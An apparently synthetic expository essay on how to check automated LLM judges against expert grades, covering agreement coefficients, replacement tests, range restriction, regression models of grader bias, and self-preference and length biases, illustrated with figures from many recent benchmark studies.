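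The judges became more consistent but still disagreed with the experts. Moving from one judge and ten articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised the generalizability coefficient from 0.711 to 0.959. Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree, rose only from 0.596 to 0.710 against the experts' consensus. At every panel size Anand tried, the judges identified 23% to 32% of the experts' top three systems, compared with 18.8% expected from guessing.

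## The view that matching experts is enough

Experts often grade the same output differently, and an evaluator who relies on one expert accepts this. On the first view of what makes an automated score acceptable, if an automated grader differs from experts by no more than they differ from one another, its scores seem as acceptable as any one expert's. Requiring closer agreement would set a standard that the experts themselves don't meet.

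This standard also adjusts to the task. Experts agree closely on whether an answer matches an answer key and much less on whether a lesson plan is good. A fixed threshold would be too easy to meet on the first task and perhaps impossible on the second.

An evaluator can also get automated scores on thousands of outputs for the price of expert grades on a few dozen. If the grader's errors are mostly random, the larger sample will give a more precise average. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of prompting a language model to grade open-ended work. It used four benchmarks with expert grades, covering essays, two kinds of biology task and attempts to get models to produce harmful content. Giving the judge a single rubric worked best, cutting the average distance from the expert grade by 9 to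 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders. More elaborate methods, such as splitting the rubric into a tree of smaller criteria, did worse than the single rubric.

In several cases the single-rubric judge was at least as accurate as nonexpert human graders, at less than a thousandth of the cost. This supports a weaker version of the view, that the judge can replace nonexperts. But the human comparison was a small pilot, and Dev and colleagues still advise benchmark developers to check a grader against domain experts before using it.

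### Tests for replacing an expert

The most direct test replaces an expert with the grader and recalculates agreement. *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent* (Slonim, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to a grader that scores Google's agent for analysing maps, satellite images and population data. A typical task is to estimate travel times to emergency obstetric care in Sierra Leone. The grader compares the agent's trace, a record of its steps and final answer, with a reference workflow merged from three experts' separate proposals.

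Three experts rated 69 traces as good, partial or poor without seeing the judge's score or knowing which configuration had produced the trace.

| Graders | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Three experts | 0.56 |
| Three experts and the judge | 0.57 |
| Judge replacing the first, second or third expert | 0.59, 0.55, 0.59 |

Replacing one of the three experts with the judge is a stricter test than adding the judge as a fourth grader. Only one of the three pairs of graders then consists of two experts, compared with three of six when the judge is added, so any weakness in the judge is diluted less. By either calculation, the judge agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another. Its average score was 0.01 higher than theirs on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the 95% interval for the experts' own alpha ran from 0.42 to 0.67, so 69 traces are too few to rule out a moderate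 difference in agreement.

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, turned the idea into a two-step test and applied it to 54 language models. The models judged 1,994 answers to questions about documents, and three expert annotators scored every answer as 0, 0.5 or 1. The first step requires a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average of the three annotators, which 36 models achieved. The second averages a model's kappa with each annotator and compares the result with the kappas between annotators:

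$$z=\frac{\kappa_{\text{judge}}-\mu_{\text{human}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{human}}$ is the average kappa for the three pairs of annotators, about 0.80, and $\sigma_{\text{human}}$ is the standard deviation of those three values. A judge counts as human-like if $z$ is between −1 and 1. Of the 36 models, 23 were human-like, four scored above 1, which Han and colleagues call super-consistent, and nine scored below −1.

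The second step catches judges that correlate well with annotators but score too harshly. But its tolerance comes from only three numbers. The published results imply a $\sigma_{\text{human}}$ of about 0.02, so a small change in how one annotator graded could change whether several judges count as human-like. The result also depends on the cut-off, since 33 of the 36 judges would count as human-like if they only had to fall within 1.96 standard deviations.

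The alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed in 2025, takes the number of outputs into account. The evaluator sets aside one expert and checks, for each output, whether the grader or that expert comes closer to the remaining experts. Let $\rho_g$ be the share of outputs on which the grader is at least as close, and $\rho_h$ the share on which the expert is. Ties count towards both. The grader beats the expert if a significance test supports

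$$\rho_g-\rho_h>-\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the time and money the grader saves. The evaluator repeats this for every expert, corrects for the number of tests, and accepts the grader if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose that on 100 outputs, the grader is closer on 20, the expert is closer on 30, and they tie on 50. Then $\rho_g$ is 0.70 and $\rho_h$ is 0.80. The grader's shortfall of 0.10 is within an allowance of $\varepsilon=0.2$, but the standard error is 0.07, which is too large to conclude at the 5% level that the true shortfall is below 0.2. With the same proportions on 300 outputs, the result is significant, and the grader passes even though it is somewhat worse than the expert. That is reasonable if the evaluator wants cheap labels, but less so if a comparison depends on small differences.

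### Thresholds from essay scoring

Testing companies faced this problem long before language models. *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) sets out criteria for programs that mark essays alongside or instead of people.

| Check | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Weighted kappa between program and human | At least 0.70 |
| Shortfall from the agreement between two humans | No more than 0.10 |
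| Difference in average score | No more than 0.15 standard deviations |
| Difference in average score within any subgroup of test takers | No more than 0.10 standard deviations |

The first check sets an absolute minimum. As a correlation, 0.70 would mean that the two sets of scores share about half their variance. The second check applies the replacement idea. With both checks, a program can't pass merely because the human markers were poor.

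The last check was designed for fairness, because a program might match human markers overall but give speakers of a particular first language lower scores than the markers do. Evaluators of AI systems can treat scaffolds or models as the subgroups and measure the mean gap between automated and expert scores for each one. The invented grader that ranked two scaffolds in the wrong order despite perfect correlations would have failed this check on both scaffolds. The replacement tests used for language-model judges usually omit this check, although comparisons between systems depend on it more than on any of the others.

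### The ceiling set by expert noise

Even a perfect grader can't correlate perfectly with experts who make random errors. Suppose each expert grade is $e=t+\eta$, where $t$ is the grade that experts would give on average and $\eta$ is one expert's random error. The reliability of one expert is the share of variance that comes from $t$:

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_\eta^2}$$

This is also the correlation to expect between two equally precise experts, because they share $t$ and nothing else. If the automated score $a$ has errors unrelated to $\eta$, its covariance with $e$ equals its covariance with $t$. The standard deviation of $e$, however, is larger than that of $t$ by a factor of $1/\sqrt{\rho}$. Therefore

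$$\text{corr}(a,e)=\text{corr}(a,t)\,\sqrt{\rho}\le\sqrt{\rho}$$

Averaging $k$ experts raises the ceiling, because $\rho$ becomes $k\rho/(1+(k-1)\rho)$.

Google's judge had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the average of three experts. If we take the experts' alpha of 0.56 as a rough value for $\rho$, that average has a reliability of 0.79, and the ceiling on a judge's correlation with it is $\sqrt{0.79}$, or 0.89. The judge's correlation with the experts' shared opinion is then about $0.72/0.89=0.81$, compared with $\sqrt{0.56}$, or 0.75, for a single expert. These figures are approximate because alpha is not quite a correlation and 0.72 is a correlation between ranks, but they support the claim that the judge is about as good as one of these experts.

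The formula also explains the super-consistent judges. If two annotators agree at 0.80, a grader that perfectly tracked their shared opinion would agree with each of them at about $\sqrt{0.80}$, or 0.89, which is more than they agree with each other. Han and colleagues suggest that such a judge might be more reliable or might judge in an oversimplified way. Without other evidence, greater reliability seems the more natural reading. A test that accepted only human-like judges would reject even a grader that tracked the annotators' shared opinion perfectly.

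The other consequence is less favorable to this view: the less experts agree with each other, the less accurate a grader has to be to match them. To agree with experts exactly as well as they agree with each other, a grader needs a correlation of only $\sqrt{\rho}$ with their shared opinion, which is 0.89 when experts correlate at 0.80 and 0.60 when they correlate at 0.36.

Matching one expert may also not be enough, because a single judge's quirks affect every score. An evaluator who would not rely on one expert to decide a close comparison between two systems has the same reason not to rely on an automated judge of equal quality.

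### When experts agree on 90% of grades and alpha is 0.36

*L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,000 tasks in teaching English as a second language, such as planning a lesson or giving feedback. Practitioners marked responses as pass or fail on each rubric criterion. They agreed on 89.8% of these judgements, yet Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.362.

Both numbers can be right because most responses passed. With an observed disagreement of 10.2%, an alpha of 0.362 implies a chance disagreement of about 16%, the rate expected if two graders each passed about 91% of criteria at random. Chance alone would then produce 84% agreement, and the experts' 89.8% is only modestly better. They may agree well on obvious passes but poorly on the less common failures, where agreement matters most for a benchmark.

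Edgell and colleagues report a kappa of 0.746 between their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the practitioners' majority verdict. In their appendix, however, this judge's kappa is 0.719, and 0.746 is the figure for another candidate, DeepSeek V3.2. The difference is small, and both figures are about twice the experts' alpha.

These figures don't show that the judge is twice as consistent as the experts. A majority verdict contains less random error than one practitioner's verdict, so agreement with it is naturally higher, as Edgell and colleagues point out. The samples also seem to differ. The accuracy and kappa in the appendix imply that about 78% of criteria passed in the judge's sample, compared with about 91% in the experts' figures, and a more even mix of passes and fails tends to raise a chance-corrected coefficient. A fair test of whether the judge could replace an expert would compare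 it with each practitioner on the same criteria, using the other practitioners as the reference for both.

Expert grades can also be a weak standard if the experts use the automated judge's rubric, because they may agree with the judge even when the rubric misses something important. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, guarded against this in a benchmark of 615 questions from business-school cases. For a subset of questions, three trained annotators each wrote their own rubric and graded the responses before seeing the automated rubric or score, so comparing their grades with the automated scores tests the rubric and the judge together.

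That check was meant to establish that automated scores rise and fall with human judgement, which is a weaker requirement than matching it. The check may be enough to support the benchmark's largest result, a gain of 23.3 percentage points from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.4. It gives little support to Claude Sonnet 4.6's 1.2-point lead over GPT-5.4, because scoring one model slightly more leniently than the other could produce a lead of that size.

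### Range restriction

Agreement coefficients also depend on how much the outputs differ in quality. In an invented case, the expert grade measures quality exactly and the automated score equals quality plus a random error. Quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.75. The correlation is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2+0.75^2}}=0.80$$

The evaluator then applies the same grader to a group of stronger models whose outputs are more alike, so that the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.5. The grader's errors haven't changed, but the correlation becomes

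$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{0.5^2+0.75^2}}\approx 0.55$$

Statisticians call this range restriction. A grader that passed a threshold of 0.80 on a mixture of weak and strong models would now fail badly, although its typical error is the same size. If an evaluator instead adds some very poor outputs to the sample, the correlation rises and the grader looks better.

Experts also agree less with each other when the spread of quality narrows, which is a good argument for the replacement tests. Suppose the experts and the grader all make random errors with a variance of 0.25. If quality has a variance of 1, any two of them correlate at 0.80. If the standard deviation of quality halves, that correlation falls to 0.50. With a fixed threshold of 0.80, the grader passes on the first sample and fails on the second, but in a replacement test it is equal to an expert on both.

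However, this protection works in only one direction, because a replacement test can't distinguish a good grader from a useless one when the outputs are nearly identical in quality. Experts will barely agree with each other beyond chance on such a sample, and a grader that assigned scores at random would agree with them almost as well. This is another reason to keep an absolute minimum alongside the comparison with experts, and to choose a sample that varies enough in quality to make the test informative.

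Slonim and colleagues chose traces with low, middle and high automated scores, which helps in this respect. But it also means the alpha of 0.56 describes a deliberately varied sample, and it could be lower for an ordinary batch of traces.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much spread can change a related statistic, the Kuder–Richardson coefficient (KR-20). KR-20 measures how consistently the items on a test, or here the lines of a checklist, rank the responses. It needs no expert grades, so an evaluator could easily mistake it for a convenient measure of the judge's reliability.

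Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten elements. Because Zhu had decided which elements went into each answer, the correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers and gave usable verdicts on 180. It was wrong on 4.72% of elements, and its totals correlated at 0.921 with the correct ones. Yet KR-20 was only 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts, and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts.

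A rule that required a reliability of 0.70 would therefore have rejected a perfect grader. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, changing only the spread of the answers moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. KR-20 measures consistency within a checklist, not agreement with experts, but the mechanism is the same as in the invented case.

Zhu finds a similar problem with two statistics that evaluators might mistake for the accuracy of a pass or fail decision. The dependability index reflects how far scores lie from the pass mark, and Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates whether a pass would still be a pass with a different choice of checklist elements. At pass marks from four to seven elements, the dependability index was between 0.54 and 0.68 on the error-free verdicts, and Livingston–Lewis accuracy was between 0.75 and 0.85. The judge's actual accuracy was between 0.90 and 0.96.

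Zhu recommends that evaluators report the spread of the correct scores next to any reliability figure, along with the value that the same statistic takes on the correct scores. They should also give separate rates for wrong passes and wrong failures. Here the judge accepted 10.4% of absent elements and rejected 0.1% of present ones, so nearly all its errors were lenient, which an overall coefficient would not show.

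The L2-Bench results contain an example of range restriction. The two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, agreed well on individual criteria, with a kappa of 0.764. But when Edgell and colleagues averaged each judge's verdicts within each of 11 teaching competencies, the two sets of averages had a rank correlation of only 0.196. Nearly all the averages were close to the maximum, so tiny differences determined the order. Edgell and colleagues reasonably treat the kappa as the better guide to whether the judges agree, but the low rank correlation matters to anyone who wants to rank competencies on that sample.

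### A good overall coefficient and an unchecked condition

The most serious problem with this view is that good agreement over a whole sample can hide errors that favour one condition, as in the two-scaffold example.

Slonim and colleagues compared four configurations of the same language model: the model alone, the model with basic tools such as web search, the model with Google's geospatial tools, and the complete agent, which adds planning and instructions for carrying out the plan. Experts graded 69 traces, of which 57 came from the complete agent, 12 from the model with geospatial tools but no planning, and none from the other two configurations.

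With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the complete agent scored 62.7 out of 100 and the configuration without planning scored 52.2. This lead of 10.5 points is the evidence that planning helps. (With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the complete agent scored 3.2 points lower.) The lead is correct only if the judge's gap is about the same for both configurations, and the reported average gap of +1 point can't establish that. Suppose the judge scored the complete agent 3 points too high and the other configuration 8.5 points too low. The average over the 69 traces would be

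$$\frac{57\times 3+12\times(-8.5)}{69}=1.0$$

which matches the reported figure. The difference between the gaps would be 11.5 points, enough to account for the whole lead. Nothing suggests that the judge behaved this way, but the pooled result doesn't rule it out.

A judge can be more generous to some configurations than to others, even when it scores all of them. Slonim and colleagues expect the ranking to hold because the same judge scored every configuration, but another of their results shows how much uneven generosity can matter. They scored answers to 44 questions about satellite data with a strict rule that required a match to two significant figures, and again with a judge that gave partial credit for near misses. Switching from the rule to the judge raised the scores of the two simpler configurations by 31 to 41 points and those of the two with geospatial tools by only about 8.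 The ranking stayed the same because the original difference was more than 60 points, but the same change would have reversed a lead of 10.5 points.

Comparisons with the simpler configurations are safer for the same reason. On the expert-workflow tasks, the model with basic tools scored 3.3 and the model with geospatial tools scored 52.2. A grading error of nearly 50 points seems unlikely. Still, the model alone scored zero because the judge gives no credit for answers from memory. No expert graded those answers, so the size of the difference depends on a rule that the validation did not test.

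L2-Bench used an even narrower sample. All the model responses in its check against practitioners came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is not one of the nine models the benchmark ranks. Sonnet 4.6 was also the judge, so its agreement with the practitioners was measured on its own responses. The top three models scored 85.5%, 84.1% and 83.4%, and Edgell and colleagues accept that differences this small could fall within the judge's systematic error.

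### Agreement in each condition

A defender of this view can answer most of these objections without giving it up. The evaluator applies the standard separately to each condition, and reports how well experts agree, how well the grader agrees with them, and the mean gap with an interval. For a comparison between conditions A and B, the interval that matters most is the one for the difference between their gaps:

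$$(\text{gap}_B-\text{gap}_A)\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{s_A^2}{n_A}+\frac{s_B^2}{n_B}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the gaps in a condition and $n$ is the number of outputs that experts graded there. If the whole interval is small compared with the lead, errors in grading are unlikely to explain it.

In the published figures for Google's agent, the judge's score differed from the experts' average by a mean of 20 points per trace, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 25 points if the gaps are roughly bell-shaped. With 57 traces from one configuration and 12 from the other, the interval extends about 16 points either side of the estimate, which is more than the 10.5-point lead. Dividing the same 69 traces evenly would reduce that margin to about 12 points, and 44 traces from each configuration would bring it just below the lead. The lead appears with only one of the two Gemini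 models, so the evaluator would need all of those traces to come from that model.

These numbers are modest for a lead of 10 points but large for small leads. The Williamson threshold for subgroups, 0.10 standard deviations, is a useful benchmark. If a grader's scores have the same spread as the experts' and correlate with them at 0.80, the gaps between the two have a standard deviation of about 0.63 times that of the expert grades. An interval of ±0.10 standard deviations then requires roughly 150 expert-graded outputs in every condition.

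The number of expert grades needed to check the 1.4-point difference between the first two models on L2-Bench depends on how much the gap between the judge's and experts' scores varies between responses. If the standard deviation of that gap were 10 points, an invented but plausible figure, experts would have to grade about 390 responses from each model to get an interval of ±1.4 points. The validation used 48 tasks. With that much expert grading, using an automated judge would no longer save much, and many evaluators would do better to report the two models as tied.

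## The view that the gap should be modelled

On the second view, evaluators should put all the scores into one regression and estimate how far formatting, answer length, the model inside the scaffold and other factors each move the automated score away from the expert grade. Measuring the gap separately in every condition soon uses up the expert grades, and if a judge scores a new scaffold more generously, separate averages don't show which factor is responsible.

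Dubois and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, argued in July 2025 for modelling the gap between automated and expert scores. They object that agreement coefficients don't separate noise from bias, which need different remedies. Suppose experts give three outputs 4, 5 and 6, and an automated grader gives them 8, 9 and 10. Krippendorff's alpha is −0.43, which is worse than chance. Yet the grader ranks the outputs in the same order as the experts, and subtracting 4 from its scores raises alpha to 1. A grader that scored erratically could also have an alpha below zero, but subtracting a constant from its scores wouldn't fix the errors.

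### Building the regression

Scores from 1 to 10 have an order, but the steps between them may be unequal. Going from 5 to 6 might take a much bigger improvement than going from 9 to 10. An ordered logistic regression therefore gives each graded output a position $\phi_i$ on a continuous hidden scale, and estimates nine cutpoints $c_j$ that divide the scale into ten scores:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{score}_i\le j)}{P(\text{score}_i>j)}=c_j-\phi_i$$

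A higher $\phi_i$ lowers the odds of scoring $j$ or less, whatever $j$ is.

The simplest version explains the position by the grader alone, as $\phi_i=\beta_0+\beta_1G_i$, where $G_i$ is +1 for the automated grader and −1 for the expert. The two then differ by $2\beta_1$. Adding a term for the language model that wrote the output lets the evaluator compare two language models and check the grader in one analysis. But this version assumes that the grader is equally generous to both. An interaction, which lets the effect of the grader depend on the language model, removes that assumption:

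$$\phi_i=\beta_0+\beta_1G_i+\beta_2M_i+\beta_3G_iM_i$$

Here $M_i$ is +1 for one language model and −1 for the other. The gap is $2\beta_1+2\beta_3$ for the first and $2\beta_1-2\beta_3$ for the second, so the two gaps differ by $4\beta_3$. Dubois and colleagues instead write the interaction with a separate coefficient for each combination of grader and language model, which extends more easily to several graders and models.

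With many graders, some will have scored only a few outputs, and their individual estimates will be erratic. Partial pooling deals with this by assuming that the severities of all the experts come from one distribution, and those of all the automated graders from another. The regression then pulls each grader's estimate towards the average for its type. For plain numerical scores, the weight on the grader's own data is

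$$w=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+s^2/n}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of severity between graders, $s$ the spread of one grader's scores and $n$ the number of outputs graded. If $\sigma=1$ and $s=2$, an expert who seems two points harsher than the others after four outputs has a weight of 0.5, and the estimate is one point. After 36 outputs, the weight is 0.9 and the estimate is 1.8 points.

Dubois and colleagues illustrate the difference between noise and bias with four questions. Two language models each answer every question 25 times, several people and automated graders score every answer, and alpha comes out below zero. The regression shows that people consistently score higher than the automated graders, while graders hardly differ in which questions they find good or bad. When the researchers subtract each grader's estimated severity on the hidden scale, generate new scores and recalculate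 alpha, it rises substantially, which shows that most of the disagreement was a constant shift.

All the data in the paper, including these scores, are simulated. So the example shows that the regression can identify a shift when there is one, but not that real graders usually differ in this way.

### The two-scaffold example as a regression

The invented comparison in which experts preferred scaffold A and the grader preferred B shows why the interaction matters. A regression with only a grader effect and a scaffold effect would put the grader two points above the experts and the difference between the scaffolds at exactly zero, because the experts' one-point lead for A cancels the grader's one-point lead for B. With the interaction, the average scores are

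$$\text{score}=5.2+1\times\text{auto}-1\times B+2\times\text{auto}\times B$$

where auto is 1 for the automated grader and 0 for the experts, and $B$ is 1 for scaffold B and 0 for A. The experts' real verdict, −1, reappears as the coefficient on $B$.

Because both graders scored every output, the evaluator can subtract the expert grade first and run the regression on the gap:

$$\text{gap}=1+2\times B$$

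Subtracting one score from the other removes anything that raises both equally, such as an easy task. The coefficient of 2 measures the bias towards B that reversed the ranking.

A grader can have the same shift on the hidden scale under both scaffolds but different gaps in points, because an output that already deserves a 9 has little room to rise. If the published comparison uses average points, the evaluator should convert the estimates back into points before deciding that the gaps match.

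### Severity and halo in twelve judges

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) provides real data on one part of the argument. Twelve LLM judges from four providers scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times each. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data. The analysis used the many-facet Rasch model, a close relative of ordered logistic regression that treats the effects of essay quality, judge severity and criterion difficulty as additive.

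On the exam's scale from 0 to 1,000, the judges' average scores spanned 219 points, from 30 above the human scores to 189 below, yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. On a set of English essays, two trained people differed in average severity by at most 1% of the score range, while the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it.

This strongly supports the claim that correlations can miss a large bias. But if one judge scores every system, constant severity cancels out when the systems are compared. Differences in a judge's severity between essay topics accounted for only 1% of the variance in the Portuguese scores, compared with 16.7% for severity itself. The study used student essays, so it provides little evidence about whether judges favour particular AI systems or scaffolds.

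Sunkavalli's analysis of halo shows how much such estimates can depend on the set-up. Halo is the tendency to let a general impression affect the marks for separate criteria, so that an essay with good arguments also gets a high mark for grammar. Sunkavalli measured it as the correlation between a grader's sub-scores that remained after the regression accounted for quality, severity and difficulty. In the planned comparison, the average correlation was 0.264 for the judges on the Portuguese essays and 0.148 for trained people on the English ones.

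The judges then scored the same English essays on the same criteria as the people, and the result reversed. On one set of essays, the median judge had a halo of 0.19, and the two people had 0.36 and 0.47. On the other set, the median judge had 0.37, and the people had 0.53 and 0.59. The same grades had given the people a halo of only 0 to 0.26 in a regression without the judges. Sunkavalli reasonably treats the question as unresolved. A difference between judges and experts is hard to interpret unless both graded the same outputs and are in the same regression.

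### How many pairs an interaction needs

A difference between two gaps is much harder to detect than an average gap. If the gaps have a standard deviation of $s$, their average over $n$ outputs has a standard error of $s/\sqrt n$. When the evaluator divides the same $n$ outputs equally between two conditions, the difference between the gaps has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{n/2}+\frac{s^2}{n/2}}=\frac{2s}{\sqrt n}$$

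When outputs are split evenly between two conditions, the standard error of the difference in gap is twice that of the average gap, so estimating the difference equally precisely takes four times as many outputs. For an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of size $\Delta$ at the 5% level, the evaluator needs about $7.84\,s^2/\Delta^2$ pairs of automated and expert scores, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the gap. If $s$ is 1.5 points, detecting an average gap of half a point takes 71 pairs, and detecting a difference of half a point between two conditions takes 284 in total.

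The number of pairs needed may be higher still, because differences in leniency between conditions are often smaller than the leniency itself. If the difference is half the size of the average gap, detecting it takes 16 times as many pairs as detecting the average gap. A validation large enough to show that a judge is too lenient may therefore be far too small to show whether it is equally lenient across conditions. Running the same tasks under both scaffolds can reduce the number of pairs needed, by half if the two gaps on a task have a correlation of 0.5.

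A change of judge is much easier to check than a change of scaffold. Both versions of the judge can score the same outputs, so the expert grade cancels:

$$(a_{\text{new}}-e)-(a_{\text{old}}-e)=a_{\text{new}}-a_{\text{old}}$$

Detecting a change in the judge does not require new expert grades. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of judge versions and found a shift in severity in each. The largest was 133 points, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced 4.5. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, although detecting the smallest, 19 points, would take about 100 essays. This check does not show which version is closer to the experts.

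### When an evaluator can claim no difference

With so little power, many tests for an interaction will find nothing significant. Such a result doesn't show that the judge's bias is the same across conditions, because a small sample can fail to detect even a large difference. To claim that there is no important difference, the evaluator needs to state in advance how large a difference would matter and then show that the whole interval for the difference lies inside that equivalence band.

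Dubois and colleagues mention a common band of −0.1 to 0.1 standard deviations, or about ±0.18 on the scale of a logistic regression. Their coding makes $\beta_1$ half the difference between the graders, so the band should apply to $2\beta_1$. For a comparison of AI systems, the lead in automated scores is a better guide to the band's width than a conventional number. If B leads by three points, a difference of less than three points between the systems' gaps can't reverse the order, and a difference within a band of ±1 would leave at least two points of the lead.

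Sunkavalli applied such a test to the judges' agreement with human scores, measured by weighted kappa, and set the band at ±0.02. When Llama 4 Maverick replaced Llama 3.3, the 90% interval for the change ran from −0.013 to 0.030. This interval includes zero but extends beyond the band, so the result is inconclusive. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the interval ran from −0.021 to −0.001. That change was statistically significant, but the interval extends slightly beyond the band, so the test narrowly failed to show that the change was negligible.

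### A judge's preference for its own family

This matters in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), a study of how descriptions of an AI model affect users' opinions of it. The 162 participants used GPT and Claude models to create images, job-application messages and humorous acronyms, and GPT-5 scored the results from 1 to 5. Members of the researchers' lab, who did not know which model had helped, rated 54 submissions for each task. GPT-5's scores were higher than theirs by 0.33 points for work produced with GPT models and by 0.15 for work produced with Claude models. The difference between these two gaps, 0.18 points, had a p-value of 0.07.

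That is weak evidence that GPT-5 is biased, and even weaker evidence that it is fair. The p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.01 to 0.37 for the difference in gap. Over the whole study, GPT-5 gave the GPT group an average of 3.76 and the Claude group 3.61, so the difference in gap, though uncertain, is larger than the GPT group's lead of 0.15. The raters' scores are also a poor reference, because the raters were not experts in the tasks and their scores correlated with one another at only 0.30 on average.

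The study's main result is safer. Morabito and colleagues tested whether telling people that a model was better or worse than it really was changed the work they produced. They used each description equally often with both model families, so a constant preference for GPT models would cancel out. But if GPT-5 especially favoured its own outputs, that preference would not cancel out in their comparison of stronger and weaker models, because GPT-5 was also the strongest GPT model in the study.

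Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) found a much larger difference in *Proof or Bluff?*, a study of mathematical proofs. They tested 11 language models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, with four attempts per problem. Four experts with experience in national team selection graded the proofs, two to each problem, for a maximum total of 42 points. Three judges then marked the proofs using the same scheme, a verified solution and an example of correct grading.

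Of the judges, OpenAI's o4-mini came closest to the experts, but it ranked the models differently. The experts gave the May version of DeepSeek-R1 an average of 12.6 points and OpenAI's o1-pro 1.2, while o4-mini gave them 12.0 and 12.8. It also ranked itself first, whereas the experts had ranked it fourth.

Petrov and colleagues report that o4-mini gave OpenAI's models 41.3% more points. According to their appendix, however, they calculated this percentage from the 95th percentile of the differences that arise when the company labels are shuffled. The figure therefore seems to describe how large a difference chance could produce, not the difference they observed. The published totals allow a more direct calculation of each judge's average gap.

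| Judge | Gap for OpenAI's four models | Gap for the other seven | Difference, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | +8.5 | +2.8 | 5.7 |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | +15.3 | +13.5 | 1.9 |
| Claude 3.7 (Anthropic) | +16.0 | +11.2 | 4.8 |

On this calculation, Anthropic's judge favoured OpenAI's models almost as much as o4-mini did, and OpenAI's other judge favoured them least. A preference for models from the judge's own company doesn't explain this pattern well. The experts noticed that o3-mini and o1-pro wrote unusually clear solutions, while some competitors produced chaotic ones. If judges mistake clarity for correctness, they will favour OpenAI's proofs whichever company made the judge. Totals from only 11 models and six problems can't establish the cause, but they give evaluators a reason not to treat every family difference as self-preference.

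Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, built a regression to separate self-preference from quality. A judge that gives its own answers the highest scores may simply write the best answers, so they include the human grade as a predictor. In simplified form, judge $j$ gives output $i$ the score

$$a_{ij}=\alpha+\delta_j+\beta_je_i+\gamma_j\,\text{own}_{ij}+\lambda_j\,\text{family}_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

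The term $\delta_j$ is how generous the judge is overall, and $\beta_j$ is how closely its scores follow the human grade $e_i$. The last two coefficients are the extra points it gives to its own outputs and to those of related models.

Nine language models answered 596 prompts and judged one another's answers, and three trained annotators graded each of the 5,364 answers. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the human grades would predict. Two older Claude models showed almost no such preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than predicted.

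A judge might favour its own text because of the writing or because of the name attached to it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) separates the two by varying the displayed label independently of the real source, using texts matched for quality. In an analysis that excluded two judges that discriminated poorly, the label had an estimated effect of 0.47 on the average score, and the real source had a nonsignificant effect of 0.08. Hiding the source from judges is therefore worthwhile, but it may not be enough. On one scored dimension, the 95% interval for the real source's effect ran from −0.06 to 0.35, which is compatible with a sizeable preference.

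### Length and a causal diagram

Researchers have been concerned about bias towards longer answers since language models were first used as judges. *Style Over Substance* (2023) found that experts, crowd workers and language models all tended to favour longer answers. GPT-4 did so most and the experts least, although the experts judged only 200 pairs.

In AlpacaEval, an early benchmark in which a judge compared each model's answers with a baseline model's, a developer could raise a model's score by making its answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction based on logistic regression. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the regression predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. The benchmark then estimates how often the model would win if that difference were zero. The correction raised AlpacaEval's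 rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, from 0.93 to 0.98.

That was a good result for a simple correction, but it came from comparing rankings of whole models with the votes of ordinary users, who may like long answers themselves. It doesn't show that the corrected scores match expert grades.

Whether such a correction makes sense depends on how the variables affect one another. Suppose the scaffold affects both the quality and the length of an output. Quality affects the expert grade and the automated score, while length affects only the automated score. If there are no other effects among these variables, holding length constant removes the bias.

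The causal diagram may also need an arrow from length to quality. For example, a scaffold might make a model check its work and report the results, which adds 200 words and improves the answer. Holding length constant would then also remove a real improvement. As *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) points out, more informative answers are usually longer. A regression that contains only the judge's scores can't determine how much of the length effect reflects better answers.

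Expert grades help because they should rise when the extra words make an answer better. The evaluator can therefore check whether the judge rewards length more than experts do. To allow this comparison, Dubois and colleagues give each grader, human or automated, its own length coefficient. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* uses a simpler measure, the judge's accuracy when the correct answer is longer minus its accuracy when the correct answer is shorter. A judge that always chose the longer answer would be right every time in the first case and wrong every time in the second.

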